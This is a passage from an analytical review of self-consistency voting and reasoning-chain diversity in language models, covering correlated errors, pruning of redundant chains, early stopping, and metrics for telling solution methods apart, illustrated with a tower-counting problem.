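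On Schupbach's account, a further agreeing result supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts it and a rival explanation of the earlier results predicts that it won't occur. How different the methods are overall matters much less. The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival was before the new result eliminated it.

Suppose several chains choose 1260 for the tower problem from a list of options. Someone who doesn't know the answer considers three explanations:

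- The answer is 1260 and the model has a sound way of finding it (50%).
- The model favours the option in that position (30%).
- Something else is responsible (20%).

Another chain with the options in the same order will probably choose 1260 under all three explanations, so it leaves their probabilities almost unchanged. If the options are in a new order, only the sound-method explanation strongly predicts 1260. If the position habit would give a different answer and "something else" would give 1260 half the time, then a model that still chooses 1260 raises the probability of the sound-method explanation to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If the position habit would also give 1260 half the time, the test would be weaker and the probability would rise only to 67%.

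The first explanation includes the soundness of the method because a fact does not by itself explain why a method produces the correct result. Harris (2025) makes this point against Schupbach in *Robustness Reexamined*. A person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works. Harris applies this to scientific models, such as simulations of epidemics, whose results come from the model and not directly from the world. The same is true of a chain of thought. The fact that the child can build 1260 towers explains why a language model writes "1260" only if the model's way of solving such problems is adequate.

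### Applying the account to chains of thought

At first, sampling another chain from the same prompt is useful because it can rule out a random slip, such as an addition error in the first chain. Once several chains agree, a random slip is no longer a plausible explanation for the answer, and more chains of the same kind would rule out little else.

A *reworded chain* adds almost nothing. If a casework solution leaves out the green case, so does a paraphrase of it. Rewording the prompt is a better test, because it can show whether a particular phrase triggered the answer. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with eight differently structured prompts, using five models and 12 test sets. The correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, by 16% on average over all 60, but the accuracy of the vote hardly changed. In one exception, Qwen2.5-0.5B performed at chance on two-option questions,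 and the new prompts pushed it towards option B, which it chose 77% of the time. The correlation rose by 90%, so varying the prompts can also introduce a shared bias.

A *different method* can rule out errors specific to the first one. The extra-cube method does not split the problem into cases, so a chain using it cannot forget the green case. But the two methods share some assumptions, such as that cubes of the same colour are interchangeable. If that assumption were wrong, both methods would give the same wrong answer.

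*Reordering the question* can rule out habits that depend on position, and Ding found that shuffling the options often changed which answer won the vote. But shuffling does not test for misconceptions about the subject, which would lead the model to the same wrong option wherever it appeared.

Agreement from a different model can rule out peculiarities of the first model's training as the cause. It is less useful against false beliefs that both models acquired from similar data, and it can't reveal a mistake in a question's official answer. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between model judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families. A new family added more than a new prompt did, but the panel's 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective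 Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven families. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and two Claude models tended to choose the same wrong options, more often than each model's general preference for certain letters would explain.

### When repeating a pattern is a fault

A model can repeat the same reasoning and still be reliable. A calculator follows the same procedure every time it multiplies two numbers, and that doesn't make it less trustworthy. A model that always solves tower problems by casework, and never forgets a case, should give the same answer in every chain. Defenders of voting can treat uniformity as a good sign, since Arbuzov and colleagues expect correct chains to cluster closely and incorrect ones to spread out.

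The objection must therefore be that the repeated pattern is shallow, meaning that it relies on features of a question that often accompany the right answer but do not determine it. Wimsatt's account of heuristics suggests how to test for this. A heuristic saves effort but doesn't guarantee a correct result, and its failures are systematic. Wimsatt conjectured that anyone who understands how a heuristic works can construct problems on which it always fails.

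If a model is reusing a shallow pattern, editing the question should expose it. The model's answer may change after an irrelevant edit, such as replacing the cubes with beads or reordering the options, or stay the same after a relevant edit that should change it.

For example, suppose the towers are 7 cubes high, which leaves two cubes unused. If the unused cubes are different colours, they can go on top of the tower in either order, so the extra-cube method counts that tower twice when it counts all the orderings of nine cubes. The correct total is 805, but a model that has only learned to count every ordering when there are cubes left over would answer 1260 again.

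Lower accuracy on edited questions would not alone establish shallow reuse, because an edit can make a question harder. With two cubes unused, casework has six cases instead of three, so a model with a sound method has more chances to make a mistake. Those mistakes should lead to different wrong totals across chains. If the model is reusing the old pattern, most chains should give the same wrong answer, 1260.

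Irrelevant edits give a cleaner test because they should leave the difficulty much the same. If random slips were the only problem, the most common answer would usually survive such an edit. If nearly all chains agree on one answer before the edit and nearly all agree on a different one afterwards, the irrelevant feature is probably determining the answer. A stable answer is weaker evidence against a repeated habit, since it rules out only habits tied to the features that changed. For example, a model could be unaffected by names, colours and option order and still omit the green case every time.

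## The case that repeated reasoning is surplus computation

The arguments so far concern how much an agreeing chain adds to the evidence for an answer. The third view concerns the computation it uses, and treats chains that repeat a settled answer as surplus. A single chain can also contain surplus computation, when a model reaches its answer early and keeps writing.

### How often chains end in the same answer

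*DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition in four open reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before they answer. The problems came from MATH-500, two years of AIME, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model wrote 16 chains per problem, which makes 120 pairs, and an automatic checker recorded whether the two chains in each pair gave the same final answer.

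| Model | Pairs | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11,870 | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13,800 | 93.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 13,785 | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80,760 | 76.2% |
| All pairs together | 120,215 | 81.6% |

The combined figure is lower than those of three of the models because the fourth contributed two thirds of the pairs. The unweighted average of the four models' figures is 88.7%. The count leaves out chains that exceeded the length limit or gave no valid answer, which may raise the shares, since chains are more likely to exceed the limit on hard problems.

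The share of matching pairs does not measure wasted computation, although Tu and colleagues infer from it that over 80% is wasted. If 16 chains split evenly between two answers, only 56 of the 120 pairs match (47%), yet 14 of the 16 chains repeat an earlier answer. An average of about 80% can also arise in different ways. All chains might agree on four problems in five and all disagree on the fifth, in which case one chain would be enough for most problems and only the rest could benefit from more sampling. Alternatively, about nine chains in ten might agree on every problem, in which case a handful of chains would be enough for each.

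The checker also recorded only whether answers matched. It would count the extra-cube and casework solutions to the tower problem as a redundant pair, and the casework solution and the incomplete one as different. The 81.6% therefore does not show how often models repeat their reasoning, which would require comparing their methods.

### Predicting a match before the chains finish

To save computation, a program must recognise a repeated chain while the model is still writing it. Similar openings are a poor guide to whether two chains will reach the same answer. When Tu and colleagues compared the first 700 tokens of each pair with SentenceBERT, a standard tool for scoring how close two texts are in meaning, the AUROC was 0.58, barely better than chance. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, reached 0.66 when asked to compare the openings and predict whether the answers would match.

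They then trained that small model for the task on pairs of chains from one reasoning model. About 80% of the pairs matched, so a judge that always predicted a match would have been right about 80% of the time but useless for finding the exceptions. One remedy was to show the small model the non-matching pairs twice as often. Another was to weight each training pair by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A pair with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and a pair with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

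The version of the paper published at ACL 2026 reports conflicting AUROCs for the trained judge, 0.71 in the abstract and conclusion but 0.87 for the best configuration in a results table. The table appears to preserve an earlier result, so 0.71 is the safer figure, and it is only slightly better than the untrained model's 0.66. The judge may get part of that score by recognising easy problems, on which almost every pair matches, rather than by comparing the two chains.

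### What pruning saves

DeepPrune uses the judge to sort unfinished chains into groups that it expects to end in the same answer:

1. Compare each chain with up to 20 members of every existing group and average the judge's predictions.
2. If the highest average is above 0.5, add the chain to that group. Otherwise start a new group, up to a maximum of 16.
3. Let up to 20 chains from the largest group finish, and return their most common answer. If every group contains only one chain, finish 32 chains instead.

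This is still a vote, but most of it happens before any chain has given an answer, because group size determines which chains are allowed to finish.

According to the abstract, the method uses 65.7% to 88.5% fewer tokens than a full vote among 512 chains, and its accuracy stays within 3 percentage points of the full vote's. The detailed results again differ, with savings from 52.5% to 91.6%. In six comparisons on AIME problems, accuracy rose in three, stayed the same in two and fell in one. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so even the largest change, Qwen3-32B's rise from 80% to 90%, is a difference of three problems. On GPQA, accuracy fell in both comparisons with complete results, from 66.2% to 63.1% and from 70.7% to 68.7%.

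DeepPrune's token savings look larger because they are measured against a vote among 512 chains. An ordinary vote among 32 chains would use about 6% as many tokens, less than DeepPrune used in any test, but Tu and colleagues do not report how accurate it would be. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the savings comes from recognising redundant chains and how much from starting with far too many.

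The reported figures suggest that sampling 512 chains improved accuracy modestly. Single chains from Qwen3-32B were right 80.1% of the time on AIME 2024 and 68.2% on GPQA, and voting across all 512 raised these to 86.7% and 70.7%. The largest gain was GPT-OSS-20B's on AIME 2024, from 80.7% to 93.3%.

Stopping rules take advantage of these diminishing returns. In a simulation by Ding, a rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus used 19.8 samples instead of 50 and made no more errors than using all 50. This is good evidence that the other 30 or so samples were surplus, but it doesn't show that the answers were right.

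### Pruning chains that read alike

Another way to save computation is to compare the reasoning itself. *Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides each chain into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and converts each thought into a vector. When thoughts from two chains have a cosine similarity above a threshold, typically 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, it stops one of the chains. It makes no comparisons for the first minute, since most chains begin by restating the problem. Similarity can be useful here despite the AUROC of 0.58 for openings, partly because the program acts only on near-identical thoughts, and only after the chains have had time to diverge.

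With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, pruning saved up to 34% of tokens and 45% of the waiting time, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the full vote on three test sets. The results were less favourable for QwQ-32B, which scored 64.4% on GPQA with a single chain and 66.8% with the full vote. One version of the pruning rule, which keeps whichever chain has the more varied thoughts, scored 64.6% and so lost nearly all the benefit of voting. A version that picks at random scored 65.8%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

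A more serious problem with pruning by similarity is that it removes votes. Suppose six chains solve the tower problem correctly in almost the same words, and four others answer 700 in four different wordings. If the program keeps only one of the six, 700 wins by four votes to one. Pruning helps if the wrong chains are the ones that resemble each other. DeepPrune avoids this problem by still counting the chains it stops towards the size of their group.

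Hong and colleagues have some evidence that R1-Distill repeats faulty reasoning more closely than sound reasoning, which fits the second view better than the third. Among pairs of its chains on GPQA with a similarity of at least 0.98, both chains were wrong in 45% and both were right in 30%. Only about 41% of single chains were wrong, so at most about 41% of all pairs could have two wrong chains, and such pairs are therefore over-represented among the near-copies. In the other 25% of near-copies, one chain was right and the other wrong, so removing a chain because it resembles another can remove the correct answer.

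Two control experiments with QwQ-32B support keeping chains that differ from one another. On AIME 2024, stopping the *least* similar chains gave 74.4% accuracy and stopping chains at random gave 77.8%, compared with 82.2% and 84.4% for the two versions of similarity pruning. However, the controls stopped a chain at every check, whether or not any two chains were alike, so their accuracy may have been lower simply because fewer chains were left to vote.

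Saving tokens does not always save time. Hong and colleagues also tested a rule that samples in batches and stops when a batch agrees. For QwQ-32B on GPQA, the rule cut the tokens per question from 119,000 to 26,000, but users would have waited about as long (315 seconds instead of 312) because each batch has to finish before the next can start.

### Steps that a chain could leave out

Surplus computation within a chain needs its own definition. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, define it by truncation. They take a chain of N steps that ended in the correct answer, cut it off after step k, and make the model answer at once. If k* is the smallest k at which the forced answer is correct, the redundancy of the chain is

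ρ = 1 − k*/N.

One problem gives the domain of log x² as x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps. In the first, it notes that x² is positive whenever x is not 0, so a and b are both 0, and it can answer correctly from that step alone. The redundancy, or the share of steps that can be cut from the end without losing the answer, is therefore 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. In the other 85 steps, the model derives the result again from several angles and considers whether "log" means the natural logarithm or a logarithm to base x. By contrast, a 45-step chain about converting between number bases had a redundancy of zero, because the model could not answer correctly when the chain was cut anywhere before the end.

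Most chains were closer to the first example. Zhai and colleagues analysed 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and test set, and in six of them the median chain needed only its first step. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the averages still ranged from 46% to 85%.

These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning is unnecessary. Because k* marks the first correct forced answer, a lucky guess at step 1 makes every later step count as redundant, even if the model would have answered wrongly at step 2. The definition also starts at k = 1, so it cannot distinguish a decisive first step from a problem the model could have answered without writing anything. The result also depends on which model answers from the truncated chain. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the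 same text, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking's chains on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%, which suggests that Qwen was supplying much of the solution itself.

A second test deleted one step at a time from a chain and kept the rest. Only 0.9% of deletions on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K changed the answer. But steps that can be deleted individually can't necessarily be deleted together. If a chain states twice that the red case has 280 towers, deleting either statement makes no difference, but deleting both might.

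Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus to training that rewards a correct final answer, whatever the length of the chain. In their mathematical model, a problem takes K successful moves, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the solver can also idle or stop. They present a proof that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal under such a reward. The proof fails if the solver can tell when it has finished, because a strategy that stops at the Kth success always earns the reward and takes K/p attempts on average, for example six when K = 3 and p = 0.5. Even then, a reward for correctness alone gives a model no incentive to stop once it has the answer.

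### Recognising when a chain has finished

Truncation tests require the tester to know the right answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) use the model's own final answer instead, so their measure also covers chains that end in a wrong answer. They asked the model for a trial answer after every step and found the first that matched its final answer. Across five models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. The model may not have settled on the answer by then, since it can reach an answer, abandon it and come back to it.

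A program monitoring the chain as the model writes it can't identify that first match, because the final answer isn't available yet. It could instead stop when several trial answers in a row agree, but when Min and colleagues applied this rule to complete chains, the first run of three identical trial answers was wrong 64% of the time on average. In about 55% of those failures, the model would have reached the correct answer if it had continued. Zhai and colleagues used a cruder rule, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This cut 68% of the words but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate number before the final calculation.

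The most thorough study of this problem is *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* by Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026). They generated complete chains, then requested an answer from earlier points in each one. On one MATH-500 problem, ten requests in a row returned 37, but the full chain reached the correct answer, 46. In 736 of 1,500 chains from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, repeated requests returned the same answer for a time, but that answer was later dropped. Of those chains, 84% ended with the correct answer.

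Mo and colleagues then tested 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, which varied in the number of trial answers and the share that had to match. They had set three standards in advance. The strictest required a rule to save at least 10% of tokens and lose at most 1 point of accuracy, and the loosest required it to save at least 30% and lose at most 3.5 points. No rule met any of the standards. One rule, which required twelve matching answers and saved 32% of tokens, stopped the model 216 times at an answer it would later have changed. In 155 of these cases the stop prevented a correction, in 16 it preserved a correct answer that the model would have lost, and in the other 45 the answer was wrong either way.

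Their explanation is that an early request forces the model to produce an answer before it has one. When they worded the request in two different ways at the same point, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. A stable early answer may therefore be a placeholder. Similarly, a correct answer extracted after one step in a truncation test does not necessarily mean that the model had settled the question by then.

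Some of the surplus can still be recovered. DEER, a rule based on how much probability the model assigns to a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, met all three of Mo and colleagues' standards. At the strictest, it saved 28% of tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Min and colleagues saved 26% without lowering average accuracy. Their method requested trial answers only when a step closely resembled the one before it, and in most cases stopped only if those answers were also consistent and confident. Both savings are well below what seems possible from the hindsight figures.

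Even when a chain's answer stays the same, its trial answers don't corroborate each other, because each comes from the same text as the previous one plus a little more. An early mistake therefore affects all of them. Mo and colleagues point out that agreement among them shows that one line of reasoning has not changed its answer. If a chain leaves out the green cubes and gives 700 as its trial answer ten times, all ten answers result from the same omission.

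### Whether separate chains are separate derivations

Separately sampled chains do not share text, so they are more plausibly independent attempts. The truncation results make this less plausible. If a model can already answer after one step, the rest of the chain may justify an answer it would have given anyway. An extra-cube chain and a casework chain would then look like two derivations of 1260, even though both rest on the same initial calculation or guess.

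How far this happens depends on whether the written steps affect the answer, and the evidence varies with the problem. Min and colleagues include tests in which a prompt told the models to skip their reasoning phase:

| Model | Test | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 94.4% | 91.8% |
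| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GPQA | 72.7% | 73.7% |

Reasoning clearly matters on the AIME problems, but the larger model loses little without it on MATH-500. On GPQA, the model could still write out its working in the answer, and it wrote 11.5% more tokens without the reasoning phase than with it, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless there. None of these tests therefore shows what the models can do with no written steps. Shen and Yao's comparison of direct and reasoned answers comes closer, and there too the effect of reasoning depended on the task.

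Sampled chains agree most often on easy problems, where the written steps probably contribute least to the answer. If so, a count of agreeing chains overstates the number of separate derivations most when agreement is high. On a hard problem, where the model cannot find the answer without working through the steps, each chain is closer to a separate calculation, although chains from one model can still make the same mistake.

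However, later steps can still serve as a check on an early answer. Suppose the model reaches 1260 before it works through the three cases, which then give counts of 280, 420 and 560. If the model would have changed its answer had the counts added up to something else, their match with 1260 is evidence for that answer. Otherwise, the casework adds no evidence.

Truncation can't separate these possibilities because it removes steps without changing their content. Altering a step would be more informative. A tester could replace the 420 in the casework chain with 430 and let the model continue. If the model answers 1270, its answer depends on the written counts. If it answers 1260 and points out the error, it is checking its work. If it answers 1260 without mentioning the error, the answer probably depended little on the written derivation, and a second chain with a different derivation should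 not count as a second confirmation.

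## How equivalent steps and methods are identified

A second derivation can confirm the first only if the two really differ, and wording is a poor guide to whether they do. Forty differently worded chains may all use the same method, so counting them as different can overstate the variety among a model's samples and make their agreement seem like stronger evidence of reliability than it is. To judge whether chains are equivalent, researchers either compute a score from the text or ask another language model.

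### Scores computed from whole solutions

Lee and colleagues compared five scores, four of which work directly on the finished text. *N-gram distance* looks at runs of n adjacent words. If G(A) is the collection of runs in text A, then

d(A, B) = 1 − |G(A) ∩ G(B)| / |G(A) ∪ G(B)|,

which is 0 when two texts have all their runs in common and 1 when they share none. With n = 2, "the red case gives 280 towers" contains five runs. The paraphrase "leaving out a red cube gives 280 towers" contains seven and shares two of them, out of ten in total, so the distance is 0.8. The false statement "the red case gives 290 towers" shares three out of seven, a distance of 0.57. By this measure, the false statement is closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

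*Self-BLEU* scores a whole set of solutions. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording, in runs of up to four words, also occurs in a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each of the N solutions in a set S, uses all the others as its references, and averages the results:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, S without sᵢ).

A high Self-BLEU means repetition, so researchers usually report 1 − Self-BLEU as the diversity. If two of three solutions are exact copies and the third has no words in common with them, the BLEU values are 1, 1 and 0. Self-BLEU is their average, 0.67, and the diversity is 0.33.

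*Embedding cosine distance* is meant to compare meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between vectors u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, which gives 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

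Real solutions to the same problem are often closer than that because they share a topic. *Reasoning Path Divergence* reports distances mostly between 0 and 0.04 for 8,986 pairs of long solutions to 100 problems. For a problem asking for the constant term of a sum of polynomial products, one solution multiplied everything out and another multiplied only the constant terms. The distance between them was 0.015, smaller than for most pairs.

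The *share of distinct equations* ignores prose altogether. A program extracts all the equations in a set of solutions, Eq(S), and computes

D(S) = |unique equations in Eq(S)| / |Eq(S)|.

The casework chain has four equations, one for each colour and one for the total. Two identical copies contain eight equations, of which four are distinct, so the share of distinct equations is 0.5. Suppose the second chain instead counts each case by choosing positions, and writes 8 × 35 = 280, 28 × 15 = 420 and 28 × 20 = 560. If the program compares equations as written, seven of the eight are distinct and the share rises to 0.875, although both chains still split the problem by unused colour.

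### Comparing solutions step by step

The fifth score, Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), tries to remove such details before it compares anything:

1. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps. Its instructions ask for the technique used in each step without the particular numbers.
2. An embedding model turns every step into a vector. For each step aᵢ of the solution with fewer steps, a program finds the closest step of the other solution and records the distance, dᵢ = minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ).
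3. The score is the average over the m steps of the shorter solution, D = (1/m) Σ dᵢ.

A summary of the extra-cube chain might read "place the unused cube on top", "match towers with orderings of all the cubes" and "count the orderings with factorials". The casework summary might read "split by the unused colour", "count each case with factorials" and "add the counts". If the three extra-cube steps lie 0.30, 0.40 and 0.05 from their nearest casework steps, the score is the average, 0.25. The actual score for the two polynomial solutions was 0.259, higher than 87% of pairs, so the summaries revealed a difference that the whole-text embeddings had obscured.

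Averaging over the shorter solution gives a more detailed version of the same argument a score close to zero, as it should, but it also misses new ideas in the longer solution. For example, a chain that solves the tower problem by casework and then checks the total with the extra-cube method would score close to zero against plain casework.

*Reasoning Path Divergence* tested the RPD score against other rules for selecting the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A judge model, Qwen3-14B, classified the two solutions as using different strategies in 53% of the pairs chosen by RPD, 48% of those chosen by embedding each summary as a whole, 40% of those chosen by embedding the full texts, and 27% of random pairs. Many of the problems had no pair of solutions with different methods, so RPD did not necessarily fail on the other 47%.

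The judge was wrong on 22 of 100 pairs that people had labelled. It missed 9 of the 50 pairs with different methods and labelled 13 of the 50 same-method pairs as different. At that rate of false positives, it would report a 26% success rate even if no pair contained different methods, so the 27% for random pairs may come almost entirely from mistakes. If the same error rates hold in the main test, the corrected success rates are about 2% for random choice, 25% for full-text embeddings and 48% for RPD. The correction makes RPD look better relative to random choice, but its lead over embedded summaries is still only five problems out of 100, and the judge read summaries of the kind that RPD uses.

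### Human labels

Lee and colleagues compared the scores with the judgments of a larger group of people. They took 20 algebra, geometry and counting problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and chose four pairs of correct, model-written solutions to each. The researchers judged that two of the four pairs shared a method and two did not. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled the 80 pairs without seeing those judgments. Each pair had two annotators, who agreed on 64 pairs (80%).

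That is less agreement than it sounds, because two people who label a balanced set at random agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.5, kappa is 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement also varied by subject. It was 91% for algebra but 67% for both geometry and counting, which corresponds to a kappa of only about a third. The tower problem is a counting problem, so it belongs to a kind on which educated people often disagree about whether two solutions use the same method. No automatic tool can be validated more precisely than that.

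### Why the scores go wrong

Judged against these labels, both n-gram distance (with n = 2) and cosine distance sometimes put solutions that used the same method far apart and solutions that used different methods close together. In one example, two solutions that relied on the discriminant of a quadratic scored as farther apart than two that used different mechanisms in similar notation. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to two causes.

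Correct solutions to a problem share set-up text whatever their method, which can make the methods harder to tell apart. To measure this overlap, the researchers took each word in a solution, computed the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaged these shares. If half of a solution's words occur in every solution and the other half in a fifth of them, its overlap is 60%. The median overlap across problems was 61.2%. Both scores separated methods much less well on problems above the median than on those below it. Each half contained only about ten problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a drop is expected when so much of the text is unrelated to the method.

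The other cause is paraphrase. When Lee and colleagues rewrote the solutions but kept their methods, small changes in phrasing and notation pushed same-method pairs farther apart than the original different-method pairs. Also changing the layout and level of detail made little further difference.

Paraphrase makes one method look like several, so a high score for variety doesn't show that a model has solved the problem in several ways. A low score doesn't show that the model has only one way to solve it, because shared text makes different methods look alike.

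### A language model as judge

Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to sort correct solutions into groups by method. In early trials, the model split solutions too readily, for example because one had an extra checking step. Under the final instructions, it should merge solutions when a difference is unclear or mostly a matter of presentation. A suggested test is whether the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both solutions; if it does, they usually belong together.

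The judge sorts solutions into groups, up to eight solutions at a time. It then sorts one representative from each group in a final round, and the rest of the group is placed with its representative. This makes the work manageable, but a single mistake about a representative misplaces its whole group.

The judge, GPT-5.2, matched the human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). It was wrong on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, so it must have been wrong on 10 of the 16 where they disagreed. The researchers themselves decided the "correct" labels for those 16. Claude Sonnet 5, which they used as a check, also scored 85%, but it missed 7 of the 64 clear pairs and 5 of the 16 disputed ones. GPT-5.2 is thus a good substitute for people on clear cases, but its verdict on disputed cases is just one more opinion.

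### One method against two, and two against three

With a judge to sort the solutions, Lee and colleagues could test the five scores on many more problems. They used 469 MATH problems for which GPT-5.2 had proposed at least three distinct methods that a small model could carry out. In each comparison, they used a score to pick which of two sets of four solutions contained more methods, so guessing would be right half the time. The easiest comparisons were between sets with one and two methods, and the harder ones were between two and three, or three and four.

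All five scores did well at telling one method from two and much worse at the harder levels. The same pattern held for solutions from three open models, for several embedding models, and on harder olympiad problems. These scores can therefore help show that a set of chains contains more than one method, but they are unreliable for counting how many.

Some of the drop may come from averaging. Four solutions form six pairs. No pairs differ in method when all four solutions use the same one, four differ when there are two methods, five when there are three, and all six when there are four. The second method therefore adds four differing pairs, while the third and fourth add only one each. Noise could hide such a small change even in a fairly good measure of distance.

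Lee and colleagues also tested single pairs, where there is nothing to average. The scores were about as good there as at one against two. This fits the averaging explanation, although the researchers conclude that the distances are at fault. RPD was particularly disappointing on single pairs. Despite its summaries and step matching, it did no better than counting shared pairs of adjacent words. RPD had come out ahead in the earlier test, but the task there was to find the single most different pair among at least ten solutions, so a score that is good only at the extremes could do well.

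All these comparisons use GPT-5.2's sorting as the reference, so they measure how well the scores agree with one judge. The conclusions did not change when the researchers repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 5, so a quirk of GPT-5.2 is an unlikely explanation.

### The shape of a set of solutions

A different way of combining distances avoids the shrinking steps, at least in principle. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, treat each text as a point and gradually raise a distance threshold. Whenever the threshold reaches the gap between two groups of points, the groups merge, until only one is left. If ℓᵢ is the threshold at which the i-th merger happens, then

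PLDiv = ¼ Σ ℓᵢ².

The name refers to the persistence landscape, a graph that shows each merger as a triangle with base ℓ, height ℓ/2 and therefore area ℓ²/4.

Suppose two wordings of the casework solution are 0.1 apart and the extra-cube solution is 0.4 from the nearer of them. The mergers happen at 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is (0.01 + 0.16)/4 = 0.0425. Because the distances are squared, the second method contributes sixteen times as much as the second wording, and an exact copy would contribute nothing. In an ideal case, where solutions are 0 apart if they share a method and 1 apart if they don't, sets with one, two, three and four methods score 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so each new method adds 0.25.

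PLDiv is calculated from distances between embeddings. If real embeddings can place a paraphrase farther from the original than a different method, PLDiv has the same problem as those distances. Lee and colleagues did not include PLDiv in their comparison.

A second version of PLDiv measures loops instead of groups. Two solutions start from the same question and end at the same answer, so if their middle steps differ, they form a loop. Ba and colleagues took pairs of correct solutions to 90 problems, nearly all from olympiads, and replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's until only one line of reasoning was left. The loop score fell by 59.5% and the group score by 9.0%. Diversity measured by Self-BLEU fell by 17.9%, while the share of distinct words rose slightly, probably because the paraphrases added new words.

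The loop version is therefore good at detecting reasoning that has become uniform. But the experimenters linked each step to the step at the same position in the other solution, and the paraphrases shortened exactly those links. They also chose the original pairs for having correct answers from different models, without checking that the methods differed. So the result doesn't show that the score can be used to tell whether two unedited solutions use the same method.

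### Merging chains into a tree

None of these scores shows *where* two solutions diverge. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, represent all the solutions to a question as one tree, which they call a BODHI-Tree. Each node holds steps that mean the same thing, and each branch marks a point where solutions continue differently. They build it as follows:

1. A language model, o4-mini, cuts every solution into steps. All solutions start at an empty root.
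2. For each solution, a judge model compares the next unused step with the node where the solution currently stands. If the step means the same as that node, or as part of it, the node absorbs the step.
3. Otherwise, the judge compares the step with each of the node's children in turn. At the first match, the solution moves to that child, which absorbs the step.
4. If no child matches, the step becomes a new child, and the solution moves there.
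5. The procedure repeats from step 2 until no solution has any steps left.

The judge, GPT-oss-120b, receives only the two statements and answers yes or no. It is instructed to ignore phrasing and variable names. For instance, it correctly identified u/log_b(u) and log_u(bᵘ) as equal.

Four correct chains for the tower problem show what the result looks like. Chain 1 is the casework chain. Chain 2 also takes red, blue and green in that order but counts by choosing positions. Chain 3 is casework that starts with green, and chain 4 uses the extra cube. If the judge accepts the two ways of counting each case as equivalent, the tree is:

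```
Start
├─ Red unused: 280 towers (chains 1 and 2)
│  └─ Blue unused: 420 (1 and 2)
│     └─ Green unused: 560 (1 and 2)
│        └─ Total: 1260 (1 and 2)
├─ Green unused: 560 towers (chain 3)
│  └─ Blue unused: 420 (3)
│     └─ Red unused: 280 (3)
│        └─ Total: 1260 (3)
└─ Unused cube on top, so count orderings of nine cubes (chain 4)
   └─ 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260 (4)
```

The tree correctly merges chains 1 and 2, whose equations look different. But it has three branches for two methods, because chain 3 works through the same cases in a different order. Branches never rejoin after they split, so the tree records "blue unused: 420" twice and the answer three times. A BODHI-Tree can show that two solutions begin with the same reasoning and where they first differ, but it can't show that they use different methods, because a new branch may contain the same steps in a different order.

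Saha and colleagues built their trees by sampling solutions to 304 AIME questions from four reasoning models and discarding the solutions with wrong answers. This left about 20,000 solutions to 235 questions, or roughly 85 per question. The trees therefore exclude chains like the incomplete tower chain, which answers 700, and can't show whether wrong chains share a mistake. Because each tree combines four models, its branches show their combined variety rather than that of any single model.

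### How much depends on the judge and on the cuts

The judge made 470,000 decisions to build the trees, about 2,000 per tree. Two of the researchers audited 100 of these decisions in context, reported a kappa of 0.90, and found five errors. Three involved stray text, and in the other two the judge treated steps with the same content as different because one gave more detail. When two stronger models made the same kind of decision, their agreement with the judge was a little lower, with kappas of 0.815 and 0.837.

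Even a 5% error rate per comparison would produce about 100 wrong decisions in each tree. A chain that depends on ten decisions would have about a 60% chance of avoiding any errors (0.95¹⁰). A single missed match separates two chains permanently, even if every later step is the same. Branches near the root, where many chains still share a path, are therefore safer evidence of real differences than branches far down.

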